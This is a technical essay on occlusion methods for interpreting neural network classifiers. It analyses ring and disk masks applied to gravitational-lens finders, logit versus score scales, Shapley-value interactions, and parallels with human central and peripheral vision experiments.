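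Loss per hidden pixel is useful as a second curve but not a good replacement for the first. Dividing by area treats the drop as a sum of equal contributions from each pixel, which is unrealistic because of saturation. It also gives wide rings a lower value when they include empty sky. If 150 arc pixels carry all the evidence, enlarging a mask that already covers them from 204 to 400 pixels would nearly halve the loss per pixel, although the network loses the same evidence.

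Comparing masks of equal area is usually better. Making the rings narrower as their radius grows keeps their area equal, but this soon becomes impractical. A ring with 236 pixels is 5 pixels wide at an inner radius of 5 pixels, 1.8 pixels wide at 20 and less than 1 pixel wide at 45. The outer rings would be much narrower than the blur, so they would remove little information.

The tester can also keep the width and hide only part of the outer ring. At an inner radius of 20 pixels, one third of a 5-pixel-wide ring contains 236 pixels, the same number as the complete ring with an inner radius of 5 pixels. The tester can rotate this segment to a random angle in each image and compare the scores. If the segment hardly changes the lens scores while the complete inner ring lowers them by 0.25, neither the number of hidden pixels nor the width of the mask can explain the difference. The segment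 is not a perfect control, because it has a different shape and lies on darker sky. A complementary control is to apply the same inner ring to galaxies without arcs, where it covers a real galaxy but no lensed light.

### Choosing the width and the centre

There is no standard rule for the width of a ring. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares occlusion maps made by masking a cat photograph with squares 10 to 90 pixels wide. It recommends 35 pixels as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness, but this choice is based on how the maps look and does not apply to other images.

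For lens images, the blur is a more useful guide to mask width. Suppose a thin Einstein ring passes through the middle of the mask and the blur is again Gaussian and 1 arcsecond wide. If we ignore the ring's curvature, a 3-pixel mask hides about 65% of its light and a 5-pixel mask about 88%. The narrower mask would therefore leave about a third of the light visible, and the network might still recognise the lens from it. Testing both widths would show how much of the dip's depth depends on this choice. Sharper images allow narrower masks. *Selection functions of strong lens finding neural networks* (Herle, O'Riordan and Vegetti, 2023) uses simulated Euclid images in which most of the blur is 0.16 arcseconds wide and a pixel is 0.1 arcseconds, so a 3-pixel mask is almost twice as wide as the blur.

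Narrow rings are also more sensitive to errors in the position of the centre. If an Einstein ring has a radius of 6.5 pixels and its true centre is 2 pixels from the centre of the mask, a mask from 5 to 8 pixels covers only 54% of the circle, while a mask from 4 to 9 pixels covers all of it. The error makes the dip shallower and wider, which could make the network seem to use a broader range of radii than it does. Near the middle of the image, even a half-pixel error can matter. The centre of a 100 by 100 image is the point where four pixels meet. A disk with a radius of 5 pixels around that point contains 80 pixels, whereas one centred on a neighbouring pixel contains 69.

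Some lens-finders tolerate larger centring errors than the masks do. More, Cañameras and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic comparison of neural networks used in discovering strong gravitational lenses*, compared networks from four teams. Two of the teams had shifted their training images at random by up to 5 or 6 pixels. Their networks could learn to recognise a somewhat off-centre lens, but a ring mask centred on the frame would miss much of it. If the lens is shifted by 5 pixels, the mask from 5 to 8 pixels covers only 21% of the same circle. A tester should therefore centre the mask on the lens galaxy in each image, not on the frame.

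### Scaling the ring to each lens

A ring mask that starts 1.3 arcseconds from the centre lies outside the arcs of a small lens and inside those of a large one. The average score over both therefore has a broad, shallow dip as the radius changes, even if every individual score depends entirely on a narrow arc. Measuring the radius as a multiple of each lens's Einstein radius would line up the arcs, and the dip should then become deeper and narrower at a multiple of 1. If it does not, the network may be responding to a fixed distance from the centre. The ring's width should stay fixed in pixels, because the blur is the same for large and small lenses.

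The simulations already record the Einstein radius, which Jacobs and colleagues used only to sort unmasked images. They note that ground-based images are not sharp enough to measure it accurately for real lenses. An even more direct test would be to find the ring radius that causes the largest drop in the network's output for each image and plot it against that lens's Einstein radius. If the network relies on the arcs, the points would lie close to a straight line.

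Another reason to separate small lenses from large ones is that Herle and colleagues found a clear preference for large Einstein radii in all three networks they trained. The two Dark Energy Survey networks, by contrast, gave similar mean scores to lenses of all sizes. In one of Herle and colleagues' data sets, the median Einstein radius was 0.84 arcseconds. It rose to 0.88 arcseconds among lenses that passed a very strict threshold, and to 1.04 with an even stricter one. They attribute the preference to arcs being easier to distinguish from the lens galaxy when they are farther from it.

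These findings may conflict less than they seem to. The first threshold, which Herle and colleagues call 8 sigma, corresponds to a lens score within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. A preference that appears only among such scores would not be visible in a plot of mean scores. The networks and images also differ, so the comparison is indirect. Plotting ring curves for separate ranges of Einstein radius, with logits instead of scores, would show whether masking removes more evidence from small lenses or large ones.

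### Later lens-finders and X-ray diffraction

Few lens-finding studies seem to have adopted the ring test. *LUMA*, from September 2026, reports about 96% accuracy on 12,000 simulated test images and interprets its network through the physical parameters of the lenses. Herle and colleagues also worked with lens parameters, and More and colleagues compared the performance of different networks on shared test sets. These approaches show which lenses a network finds, which is often what astronomers need to know, but not which part of the image led to the score.

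Lim, Bellec and colleagues (2021) ran a related test in materials science. In *A convolutional neural network for defect classification in Bragg coherent X-ray diffraction*, they trained a network to detect dislocations, which are line defects in a crystal, from the crystal's X-ray scattering pattern. Each pattern is an array of 64 by 64 by 64 points. They moved a solid spherical mask with a radius of 13 pixels through one simulated pattern from a crystal with a screw dislocation, one of two types that the network distinguishes. The mask hid about 3.5% of the array at a time. The score for the correct class was 87% without the mask and fell sharply when the mask was near the centre, where the pattern is brightest.

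This shows that the network needed the central region for that pattern, but one example cannot show how general the result is. The sphere is also too large to locate the information precisely. A screw dislocation can produce a ring-shaped signal around the centre, and a solid sphere may hide both the ring and the space inside it. Thin spherical shells could separate the two. Shells would suit these patterns because Lim and colleagues centre each one in the array and found that orientation matters little. When they rotated a measured screw pattern at random 200 times, the network still gave the correct class in 93% of cases. However, the difference in size between masks would be a bigger problem than in two dimensions. A shell 3 pixels thick contains about 110 points at inner radius 0 and about 5,000 at inner radius 10.

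## Disk masks of growing size

A ring mask hides one band of the image and leaves the rest visible, including the centre. Each larger disk mask hides the area the previous disk hid, plus a thin band around it.

### Building a disk curve

The procedure is the same as for a ring curve, except that for each radius r, starting at 0, the tester overwrites every pixel less than r from the centre. If sᵢ(r) is the correct-class score of image i behind a disk of radius r, the disk curve for n images is

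D(r) = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ(r)

D(r) is the network's score when everything within radius r is hidden, so it describes what the network can do with the pixels outside the disk. Testing what it can do with only the pixels inside requires an inverse disk mask, which hides everything beyond a given radius.

A disk of radius w is the same mask as a ring of width w with an inner radius of 0, so the two curves share that point. At larger radii, the drop in D between two disk radii is the effect of hiding the band between them when the centre is already hidden, whereas a ring mask gives the effect of hiding the same band with the centre visible.

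The disk curve resembles the deletion curves that Sarpong and Commey describe for grading saliency maps. For a deletion curve, the tester removes pixels in the map's order of importance, and the prediction should fall quickly if the map is good. Growing disks always cover pixels from the centre outwards, regardless of which pixels most affect the prediction.

### The lens-finder results

Jacobs and colleagues used disks with radii from 0 to 35 pixels and filled them with zeros. Network A's mean score for simulated lenses was 0.85 at a radius of 0.9 arcseconds and 0.12 at 2 arcseconds. They report that Network A classified most lenses as non-lenses once the radius reached 1.5 arcseconds, and Network B did so at just over 1 arcsecond. Non-lens scores did not fall at any radius in either network.

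| Disk radius (arcseconds) | Disk radius (pixels) | Pixels hidden | Share of image | Network A on lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 37 | 0.4% | mean score 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 102 | 1.0% | most classified as non-lenses |
| 2.0 | 7.6 | 182 | 1.8% | mean score 0.12 |
| 9.2 | 35 | 3,848 | 38% | no figure in the text |

A 2-arcsecond disk hides about 1.8% of the image, yet it makes Network A reject nearly all the lenses. This suggests that the position of the hidden pixels matters more than their number, but the disk curve cannot prove it because the radius and the area grow together. A simple control would be to place disks of the same size well away from the centre.

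The statement about most lenses may be based on the radius at which the mean score crosses 0.5. A straight line between Network A's two reported scores crosses 0.5 at 1.43 arcseconds, which is consistent with the statement. But the mean score does not determine how many lenses score below 0.5, so verifying the statement would require a count of the rejected lenses at each radius.

Network B's faster decline is expected from its training, since even a small disk hides the brightest part of the lens galaxy, which was a useful clue for this network. However, the decline may also reflect Network B's tendency to classify degraded images as non-lenses, because a black disk over the middle of a galaxy severely degrades the image.

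Network A's score of 0.12 at a disk radius of 2 arcseconds is surprisingly low for a network that relies on arcs. If the Einstein radii were spread evenly between 1.0 and 2.7 arcseconds, 41% of the lenses would have one larger than the disk. Those lenses could average no more than 0.29, even if all the others scored 0. Yet a thin ring at 2.35 arcseconds, the middle of their range, would have about 80% of its light outside the disk if the blur is Gaussian and 1 arcsecond wide.

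One possible explanation is that the test set, like the training set, contains mostly small lenses. Another is that Network A needs both the lens galaxy and the arc, even though the galaxy alone did not separate the classes in training. A third is that the black disk itself affects the score. Separate disk curves for small and large lenses would test the first explanation. If it is correct, the score of the large lenses should stay high until the disk reaches their arcs.

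### How much of the "information" lies within 1 arcsecond

Jacobs and colleagues use the fall in score to approximate how much lensing information lies within each radius. They conclude in the text that about 85% of the information Network A uses is within 1 arcsecond. They give a figure of 90% within 2 arcseconds in the caption of the accompanying plot.

Only the caption fits the reported scores. If the unmasked score is close to 1, scores of 0.85 at 0.9 arcseconds and 0.12 at 2 arcseconds mean losses of about 15% and 88%. The text seems to give the share of the score that remains as the share lost. For the text to be right, the mean score would have to drop from 0.85 to about 0.15 between 0.9 and 1 arcsecond, a distance of less than half a pixel. Network A would then have rejected most lenses by 1 arcsecond, well before the 1.5 given in the caption. Linear interpolation between the reported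 scores suggests a loss of about 22% at 1 arcsecond.

The caption's 90% is still a share of the lost score, which is a poor measure of evidence. In the made-up lens, the two halves of the arc carry equal evidence, but hiding the first lowers the score by 0.12 and then hiding the second lowers it by another 0.76. Treating these losses as a measure of information would wrongly assign 87% of it to the half hidden second.

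The network and the image are the same with either mask, so the mask alone determines which half of the arc is covered second. A disk that grows outwards covers the outer part second, so that part gets most of the credit, whereas an inverse disk mask that closes in from the edge of the frame gives most of the credit to the inner part.

### Why logits are the better scale

On the logit scale, each half of the arc costs 4 units in either order. The reason is a form of Bayes' rule that *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* uses. As that paper (2019) shows, the log-odds of a class split into a starting value and the evidence from the data:

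log [P(lens | image) / P(non-lens | image)] = log [P(lens) / P(non-lens)] + log [P(image | lens) / P(image | non-lens)]

If two parts of the image are independent within each class, the last term splits into a sum with one term for each part. With two classes, the log-odds of a softmax score are exactly the gap a − b between the logits, so evidence that adds up in Bayes' rule also adds up in the gap. In the made-up lens, the bias of −2 corresponds to the starting value and the arc contributes the other 8 units. In a real image, blurring spreads light across neighbouring pixels, so they are not independent and the sum is only approximate.

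Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, measured the effect of hiding a patch in this way, as a difference in base-2 log-odds. Hiding each half of the arc would lower the log-odds by 5.8 of their units. A score of 1 has infinite odds, so they first replaced each score p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training images and K the number of classes. With 300,000 training images and two classes, this caps the log-odds at about 18 units. A tester who can record the logits directly does not need the correction.

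The tester should record the gap a − b, not just the lens logit, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the lens logit but not the gap. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that altering a network in this way can badly distort heatmaps based on a single logit without changing the softmax scores.

For Network A, the choice of scale could change the conclusion. Suppose every lens behaved like the average one, scoring 0.85 at 0.9 arcseconds and 0.12 at 2. The share of the loss that had already happened by 0.9 arcseconds then depends on the unmasked score:

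| Unmasked score | Share of score loss by 0.9 arcseconds | Share of logit loss by 0.9 arcseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 12% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 16% | 43% |
| 0.999 | 17% | 58% |

Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same on a plot, but the difference between them determines whether more or less than half of the evidence disappears in the first 0.9 arcseconds. Real lenses also differ from one another, so the published means are not enough to recover the logit curve.

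The same problem affects comparisons between networks. If the average logit were 8 for Network A and 5 for Network B, and each disk lowered both logits by the same amount, Network B's score would fall below 0.5 at a smaller radius even though it relied no more on the centre. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports such a case among detectors of faked images. The better detectors gave scores so close to 1 that an initial deletion-curve analysis ranked the detectors in the opposite order to every other measure.

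Saturation can make a single map harder to interpret. Waqas (2026), in *Sky Monitor AI*, trained networks to tell clear night skies from cloudy ones and replaced patches of 32 by 32 pixels with blurred copies. In frames that scored between 0.99 and 1.00, no patch changed the score by more than 0.006, while in uncertain frames the changes reached 0.35. Waqas concludes that confident predictions draw on the whole image, but saturation could also explain the result for the most confident frames. A patch that lowers an uncertain score from 0.50 to 0.15 lowers the logit by 1.7, and the same drop in logit would lower a score of 0.999 by only 0.005. It would lower a score of 0.99 by 0.044, so saturation could not explain the result for frames near 0.99.

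The logit scale suits Waqas's networks especially well because they average the last feature map over all positions and apply one linear layer. The logit gap is therefore exactly the mean of local values, one for each position. Each local value still depends on a wide patch of the image, so hiding one pixel can change many of them.

Logits do not work better for every method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) averages gradients along a path from a simplified image to the real one, and switching from scores to logits made its results worse in all nine settings tested. One possible reason, described in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), is that the softmax curve flattens near a score of 1. This shrinks the gradients, which can damp unhelpful ones from the saturated part of the path, though in a disk test the same flattening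 hides the loss of real evidence.

Logit curves can also mislead in practice, because a fall from 15 to 10 looks large but changes no classification, and a few extreme images can dominate the mean. It makes sense to publish the median logit gap alongside the mean score, since astronomers who select candidates by score need to know when a lens would drop off the list.

### Neither scale measures Shannon information

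In Shannon's theory, the information that an image carries about its class is the average amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the class. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write it as

I(image; class) = H(class) − H(class | image)

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With equal numbers of lenses and non-lenses, H(class) is 1 bit, so no part of the image can carry more than 1 bit on average. The 8 units of evidence in the made-up arc come to 11.5 in base 2. Log-odds are therefore a different kind of quantity.

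*Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives two conditions under which hiding pixels measures information. The network must output the true probability of each class, and the tester must average that output over all the ways the hidden pixels could plausibly look, given the visible ones. This average is then the probability of each class given the visible pixels, and the mean logarithm of the correct class's score equals the mutual information between the class and the visible pixels, apart from a constant. Filling the hidden pixels with zeros would be correct only if those pixels were always zero.

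The disk results are far from meeting these conditions. If they held and lenses and non-lenses were equally common, a fraction p of the images with a lens probability of p would be lenses. The mean correct-class score would then be twice the average of p² over all images for lenses, and twice the average of (1 − p)² for non-lenses. Since p would average 0.5, these two means would be equal and at least 0.5. Network A's mean lens score was 0.12 at 2 arcseconds, while its non-lens scores had not fallen. An ideal classifier with no evidence left would score 0.5 on every image, so the part of the fall below 0.5 reflects a shift towards the wrong class.

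Jacobs and colleagues mention a measure closer to information, the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the correct-class score, but they preferred the score because it is easier to interpret. In the made-up lens, covering the first half of the arc raises the cross-entropy by 0.18 bits, and covering the second half raises it by another 2.89. The two halves hold equal evidence, but half an arc is nearly enough for the network to recognize the lens, so the other half adds little while the first is visible. The effect of covering a region therefore depends on what the network can still see as well as on how much evidence the region holds.

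Xu and colleagues define usable information as the information that a given family of predictors can extract. An encrypted message may contain a great deal of Shannon information about an enemy's plans but almost none that a reader without the key can use. Their definition uses the best predictor in the family for the given input. A fixed lens-finder trained without black disks may be far from the best predictor for masked images. An estimate based on its cross-entropy can therefore only underestimate the usable information left outside the disk, and a network trained on masked images might extract more.

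### Reporting a half-loss radius

The half-loss radius is the disk radius at which the curve has fallen halfway from its unmasked value to its floor, the level it reaches with the largest disks. For Network A's mean score, linear interpolation gives about 1.3 arcseconds if the floor is 0.12 and 1.4 arcseconds if it is 0. On the logit scale, the radius could be less than 0.9 arcseconds, as the row for an unmasked score of 0.999 shows. Reports of the radius should therefore include the scale, the unmasked value and the floor.

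Ko, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *AI-interpreted Optical Scattering for Robust and Focal Depth-Aware Imaging*, provide a useful model. They recorded handwritten digits with a camera, with or without a light-scattering material in the way, and covered the centre of the 384 by 384 pixel images with black disks of 20 to 192 pixels in radius. One network reconstructed the digit and another classified the reconstruction. Without scattering, they fitted the accuracy A with the curve

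A(r) = A_min + (A_max − A_min) / (1 + (r/c)ᵏ)

where c is the half-loss radius and k the steepness. They found c = 141.3 pixels, close to the radius at which the disk reaches the edge of the digits, and k = 6.69.

The fit for scattered light is a power of the visible area, (1 − r²/192²)^α, with α between 0.69 and 0.76. This gives a half-loss radius of about 149 to 153 pixels, close to the 141 pixels without scattering. Accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, without scattering, but it fell much less with scattering. Reporting the half-loss radius without the lowest accuracy would hide this difference.

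The largest disk should be big enough to show where the floor is. At 192 pixels, the fitted curve for unscattered light has completed only 89% of its fall, so its floor is partly extrapolated. The 35-pixel disks of Jacobs and colleagues avoid this problem because they extend far beyond the arcs.

The tester can estimate the uncertainty of the half-loss radius with a bootstrap, drawing as many images as the test set contains, with replacement, and recalculating the radius. Each image's scores at all radii must be drawn together, because they are strongly related. After 1,000 repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting radii give a 95% interval. *Change point detection with multiple alternatives reveals parallel evaluation*, a study of perception, estimates a 50% threshold in a similar way but labels the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile a 95% interval, although it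 covers only 90%.

Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, studied such intervals for thresholds in perception experiments. They found that where the points are measured strongly affects how reliable the interval is, and that the choice of fitted curve can change its width. For a disk curve, this is a reason to test closely spaced radii around the steep part and to check the fit against plain interpolation.

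With 5,000 lenses, the standard error of the mean score is at most 0.007. The curve falls by about 0.66 per arcsecond between the two reported points, so the standard error of the half-loss radius would be about 0.01 arcseconds. A centring error of even one pixel could easily affect the radius more, and differences between networks may too. Ko and colleagues averaged over five training runs, but Jacobs and colleagues tested only one network for each training set. Resampling the images cannot show how much the radius would change if they retrained the same network.

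## What rings and disks show together about redundant information

A ring mask can hide a band of the image while leaving the centre visible, whereas a growing disk hides the same band when the centre is already hidden. If hiding the band has a different effect in the two tests, its contribution depends on whether the network can see the centre. This comparison can reveal redundant information that the ring curve alone would not show.

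### Matching a ring to a step of the disk

Divide the image into the centre C, the band A between radii r and r + w, and everything outside it, O. Let v be the logit gap when only the listed regions are visible. Then

ring effect of A = v(C, A, O) − v(C, O)

disk step over A = v(A, O) − v(O)

The disk step is the further drop in the logit gap when a disk mask grows from radius r to r + w. If each region adds a fixed amount to the logit gap, the ring effect and the disk step both equal the amount the band adds. If they differ, the band and the centre interact. If the ring effect is smaller than the disk step, the centre can partly stand in for the band, so the two are redundant. If the ring effect is larger, the band contributes more when the centre is visible.

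The comparison between the ring and disk tests has to use logits, because saturation on the score scale would make the two halves of the arc in the made-up lens look strongly redundant even though their evidence is additive. Both tests also need the same images and fill value, and the disk radii must match the ring's inner and outer radii.

A match at one band does not rule out every interaction. If A is redundant with a band farther out, the two effects of A still match because the outer band stays visible in both tests. The mismatch appears at the outer band, so the tester should compare all the bands. Even that comparison can miss interactions, because a band's redundancy with one inner region can cancel out its cooperation with another.

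### Two rings and three networks

Suppose all the evidence in an image lies in two rings, A and a larger ring B. The output is 1 when both are visible and 0 when neither is. The table compares a network for which either ring is enough, a network that needs both, and a network whose output rises by 0.5 for each visible ring.

| Test | Either suffices | Needs both | Adds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from hiding only A | 0 | 1 | ½ |
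| Loss from hiding only B | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Loss when a disk covers A | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Further loss when the disk also covers B | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Output with only A visible | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Output with only B visible | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Shapley value of each ring | ½ | ½ | ½ |

For the network that can use either ring, the ring curve is flat, so a tester who ran only ring masks would wrongly conclude that neither ring matters. The disk curve shows that they do matter, but the whole loss appears at B. For the network that needs both rings, the whole loss on the disk curve appears at A. Within each network, the two rings play identical roles, so these positions reflect only the order in which the disk covers them.

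Hiding each ring separately gives losses that add up to 0, 2 and 1 in the three networks, while hiding both together always gives a loss of 1. Comparing the sum with the joint loss therefore distinguishes the three cases. A mask that hides everything except one ring also distinguishes them, because it tests directly whether that ring is enough.

### Occlusion as one term of a Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Here the players are image regions. Sarpong and Commey call the set of visible regions a coalition, and a value function gives the output for each coalition. If the tester always fills the hidden regions with the same value, the value function is the network's output on the masked image.

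For n regions, the Shapley value of A is

φ(A) = Σ [ |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S with A) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other regions and |S| is the number of regions in it. Each term is the gain from revealing A when the regions in S are already visible. Hiding A alone gives the term in which S contains all the other regions. That term has a weight of 1/n. With ten rings, it is one of 512 terms and has a tenth of the total weight. *Explaining by Removing* makes the same point in general: occlusion puts all its weight on one marginal contribution and so neglects complex interactions.

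A disk step is another term in the sum, the one in which the only other visible rings are those outside A. A growing disk removes the rings in one fixed order, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders. With two rings there are only two orders, so a disk growing outwards and a mask closing in from the edge together give the exact Shapley values. With ten rings there are more than 3.6 million orders, and these two masks cover two of them.

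Shapley values usually take too long to calculate exactly for images. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), image applications have to use sampling or approximation because the number of coalitions grows exponentially. Samek and colleagues describe algorithms that try a few of the possible masks and fit a linear model to the outputs. Exact calculation is practical for rings because there are so few of them. Ten rings, each 5 pixels wide, cover a lens cutout from centre to edge and have 1,024 possible combinations, about a tenth of the runs that a mask sliding one pixel at a time would require.

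But each ring's Shapley value is ½ in all three networks, so it cannot show whether the rings are redundant. *A Good Initialization* also warns that a region with a strong average contribution may be redundant with another, and that a region may become decisive only in a particular combination. The tester can tell the networks apart by keeping the 1,024 individual outputs, not just the ten averages.

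### Which interactions a mask gets credit for

The interaction between A and B measures how far their joint effect departs from the sum of their separate effects:

J(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

The interaction between rings A and B is −1 if either ring suffices, +1 if both are necessary, and 0 if their contributions add. When other regions are visible throughout, the interaction equals the loss from hiding A, plus the loss from hiding B, minus the loss from hiding both. Three masks are therefore enough to measure it.

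Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, proved how several methods divide such interactions among the inputs. They expand the network's output around a baseline image, such as one filled with zeros, in powers of each pixel's difference from the baseline. Terms that involve only one pixel make up its independent effect, and terms that involve several pixels make up their interaction. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, had already separated these terms in a second-order expansion, where the interaction between two pixels depends on how much the output's slope with respect to one pixel changes as the other gets brighter.

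The 2023 theorems show that hiding one input credits it with its independent effect and all of every interaction it belongs to. The Shapley value credits it with the same independent effect but only an equal share of each interaction. For the network in which either ring suffices, each ring has an independent effect of 1 and the interaction is −1. Occlusion therefore gives each ring 1 − 1 = 0, and the Shapley value gives it 1 − ½ = ½.

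Deng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy network that recognises a study room. Its output is 3 if a book is present, plus 2 if a desk, a lamp and the book are all present. Hiding the book lowers the output by 5, and hiding either the desk or the lamp lowers it by 2. The drops for the three objects add up to 9, although the output with everything visible is 5. The Shapley values are 3⅔ for the book and ⅔ each for the desk and the lamp, which add up to 5.

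Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method should distribute each interaction exactly once, so occlusion fails their test. Their objection is fair if the losses are treated as shares of the output. But hiding the book does lower the output by 5, and someone who wants to know what happens without the book needs that number. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that choosing between methods usually means choosing which mathematical properties to keep.

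By the theorem, a larger mask gets credit for every interaction that involves at least one of its pixels. The usual occlusion map assigns the whole loss to each pixel under the mask, including pixels that took no part in the interaction. A ring that crosses a small part of an arc could get credit for the combination of that part with the lens galaxy, and the map would assign that credit to every pixel in the ring.

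The derivation requires a smooth network, but many image classifiers have units whose response bends sharply. Deng and colleagues treat a smoothed version of such networks as a guide. The smoothness requirement matters less in practice because they also prove that their interaction equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory. For two regions, the dividend is the formula for J above, which can be computed from the network's outputs on masked images without derivatives.

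*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) defines a related interaction using Shapley values, so it averages over different sets of other visible regions. This interaction is also negative when two patches carry nearly the same information. Averaging makes the measure more general, but it can hide that two regions are redundant in some contexts and complementary in others.

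### Inverse disk masks

An inverse disk mask leaves visible exactly what a disk mask of the same radius hides, so the two masks test the centre and the surround separately. As the radius grows, the network's score usually falls under the disk mask and rises under the inverse disk mask. The two scores are equal at the critical radius, where the network does as well with only the centre visible as with only the surround.

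The height of the crossing shows how evidence from the centre and the surround combines. If their contributions add, the logit gap at the crossing is halfway between its values for the intact and fully masked images. A higher crossing means that the centre and the surround are redundant, and a lower one means that both are needed for the classification. Scores can also mislead here, because additive evidence can look redundant. If a radius divided the arc of the made-up lens into equal halves, additive evidence would give a score of 0.88 for each half alone, which could suggest that either half suffices.

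### Windows and scotomas in human vision

Vision researchers use the same pair of masks under different names. A window shows only the centre of the visual field, as an inverse disk does, and a scotoma hides the centre. *Focal and Ambient Processing of Built Environments* (Rooney, Condia and Loschky, 2017) compares the scotoma condition to age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision, and the window condition to glaucoma.

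Larson and Loschky (2009), in *The contributions of central versus peripheral vision to scene gist recognition*, used both masks to find out which part of the visual field people need to recognise a kind of scene. They showed 100 students photographs from ten categories, such as beaches and streets. Each photograph was 27 degrees of visual angle wide and appeared for 106 milliseconds. The students then saw a category name and judged whether it matched the photograph. The name was correct half the time, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Students who saw whole photographs reached 0.953.

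| Radius | Share of picture inside | Accuracy with only the centre | Accuracy with only the surround |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.4% | 0.570 | 0.944 |
| 5° | 10.6% | 0.860 | 0.947 |
| 10.8° | 50% | 0.922 | 0.887 |
| 13.6° | 78.5% | 0.950 | 0.767 |

Hiding the central 5 degrees made no significant difference, although those 5 degrees alone were enough for 86% accuracy. A tester who used only the scotoma would have missed how useful the centre is. When the centre and the surround each made up half of the picture, the centre gave higher accuracy.

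Linear interpolation between the measured points puts the crossing at about 9 degrees, where accuracy is about 0.90. Either part alone is then almost as good as the whole picture, but this is weak evidence that the two parts carry the same information, because accuracy cannot rise far above 0.90. If the parts gave independent evidence with normally distributed noise, and people combined it perfectly, 0.90 from each part would predict about 0.97 for the whole picture. The actual 0.953 is only slightly lower, and occasional lapses of attention could explain the difference.

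In a second experiment, Larson and Loschky measured the critical radius more carefully. They showed 18 students circular photographs for 24 milliseconds and tested radii of about 6.0, 7.6 and 9.2 degrees. The curves crossed at 7.4 degrees, so the central 30% of the picture was as useful as the other 70%. Far more of the human visual cortex processes the centre of vision than the edges. If that alone determined the result, the critical radius would have been 2.4 or 3.1 degrees, depending on the model of the cortex. The individual critical radii averaged 7.48 degrees, excluding four students whose curves crossed more than once or outside the tested range.

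Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi (2025), in *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task*, also found that the centre is more efficient. Twelve people sorted scenes into four categories. They reached threshold accuracy with a central window that showed about 3% of the picture, or with a central scotoma that left about 14% visible. The largest scotoma left only a ring 5 pixels wide at the edge of a picture 400 pixels in radius, which is equivalent to a mask that keeps a single ring. Johnson, Soni and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct roles of central and peripheral vision in rapid scene understanding*, simulated both kinds of vision loss with masks that followed the viewer's gaze.

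Wang and Cottrell (2017), in *Central and peripheral vision for scene recognition*, repeated the human experiments with three kinds of convolutional network. They further trained networks that could already classify scenes on the ten categories. Before the test, they blurred each picture towards its edges to imitate the retina and enlarged its centre to imitate the visual cortex. The critical radius was 7.70 degrees for AlexNet, 8.05 for GoogLeNet and 8.25 for VGG-16, with a mean of 8.00.

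Wang and Cottrell report that this mean, 8.00 degrees, lies within the 95% confidence interval of the human result. However, Larson and Loschky give a standard deviation of 0.68 degrees for 14 people, which makes the interval for the human mean about 7.1 to 7.9 degrees. The networks' mean is slightly above that interval, though well within the range of individual people. The critical radii of networks and people are similar, but the data do not show that they are equal.

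The network experiments help separate the effect of area from that of content. In the unstretched pictures, the surround beyond 5 degrees has 8.4 times as many pixels as the centre. After the centre is enlarged, the surround has only about a third as many, yet it still gave higher accuracy, so the number of input pixels cannot explain the advantage. The habit of placing important objects in the middle of a photograph cannot explain it either, because the surround kept its advantage when Wang and Cottrell centred the masks on four other points. The choice of centre did matter, though, as VGG-16's accuracy with a 5-degree window fell from over 75% in the middle to about 65% elsewhere.

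New networks trained only on the surround of each picture had an accuracy of 0.687 on whole pictures, and those trained only on the centre had 0.500, compared with 0.715 for networks trained on whole pictures.

### Why one ring costs the lens-finders so little

Jacobs and colleagues found that no single ring lowered the mean lens score by more than about a quarter, while a 2-arcsecond disk removed nearly all of it. This resembles the result for a network that needs only one of two rings, whichever is visible. But the disk covers as much of the image as several rings, so a fair comparison has to mask the same band with both shapes.

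For Network A, interpolation puts the score behind a 1.3-arcsecond disk at about 0.58. Enlarging the disk to 2 arcseconds lowers it by another 0.46. A 3-pixel ring over almost the same band costs only about 0.25, so on the score scale the band matters more when the centre is missing. On the logit scale, the result depends on the unmasked score. If every lens behaved like the average one, the effects would be as follows:

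| Unmasked score | Ring effect (logits) | Disk step (logits) | Apparent relation between band and centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.8 | 2.3 | redundant |
| 0.97 | 2.4 | 2.3 | nearly additive |
| 0.99 | 3.5 | 2.3 | work together |

The published means are therefore compatible with redundancy, additivity, or a network that combines the band with the centre. Individual logits would show which of these is correct. The comparison is also weaker because the ring's width is uncertain, as is which network had the lowest ring score.

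Differences in Einstein radius between lenses probably explain much of the contrast between masking one ring and masking a large disk. If every score depended entirely on one thin arc, and the arcs of different lenses were spread evenly over four rings, masking any one ring would lower the mean score by a quarter. A disk over all four would remove the whole score, even though no single image contained redundant information. But this variation cannot explain a mismatch between the ring effect and the disk step for the same band, because the mean mismatch is the average of the mismatches in individual images and is zero if each of those is zero.

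Ring and disk results could differ because the images of the background source carry redundant information. A source that is not perfectly aligned with the galaxy often appears as a bright arc on one side of it and a fainter image on the other side, closer to the center. A narrow ring may hide one and leave the other visible, while a large enough disk hides both. The blur adds to this effect by spreading some of the light beyond the edges of the ring.

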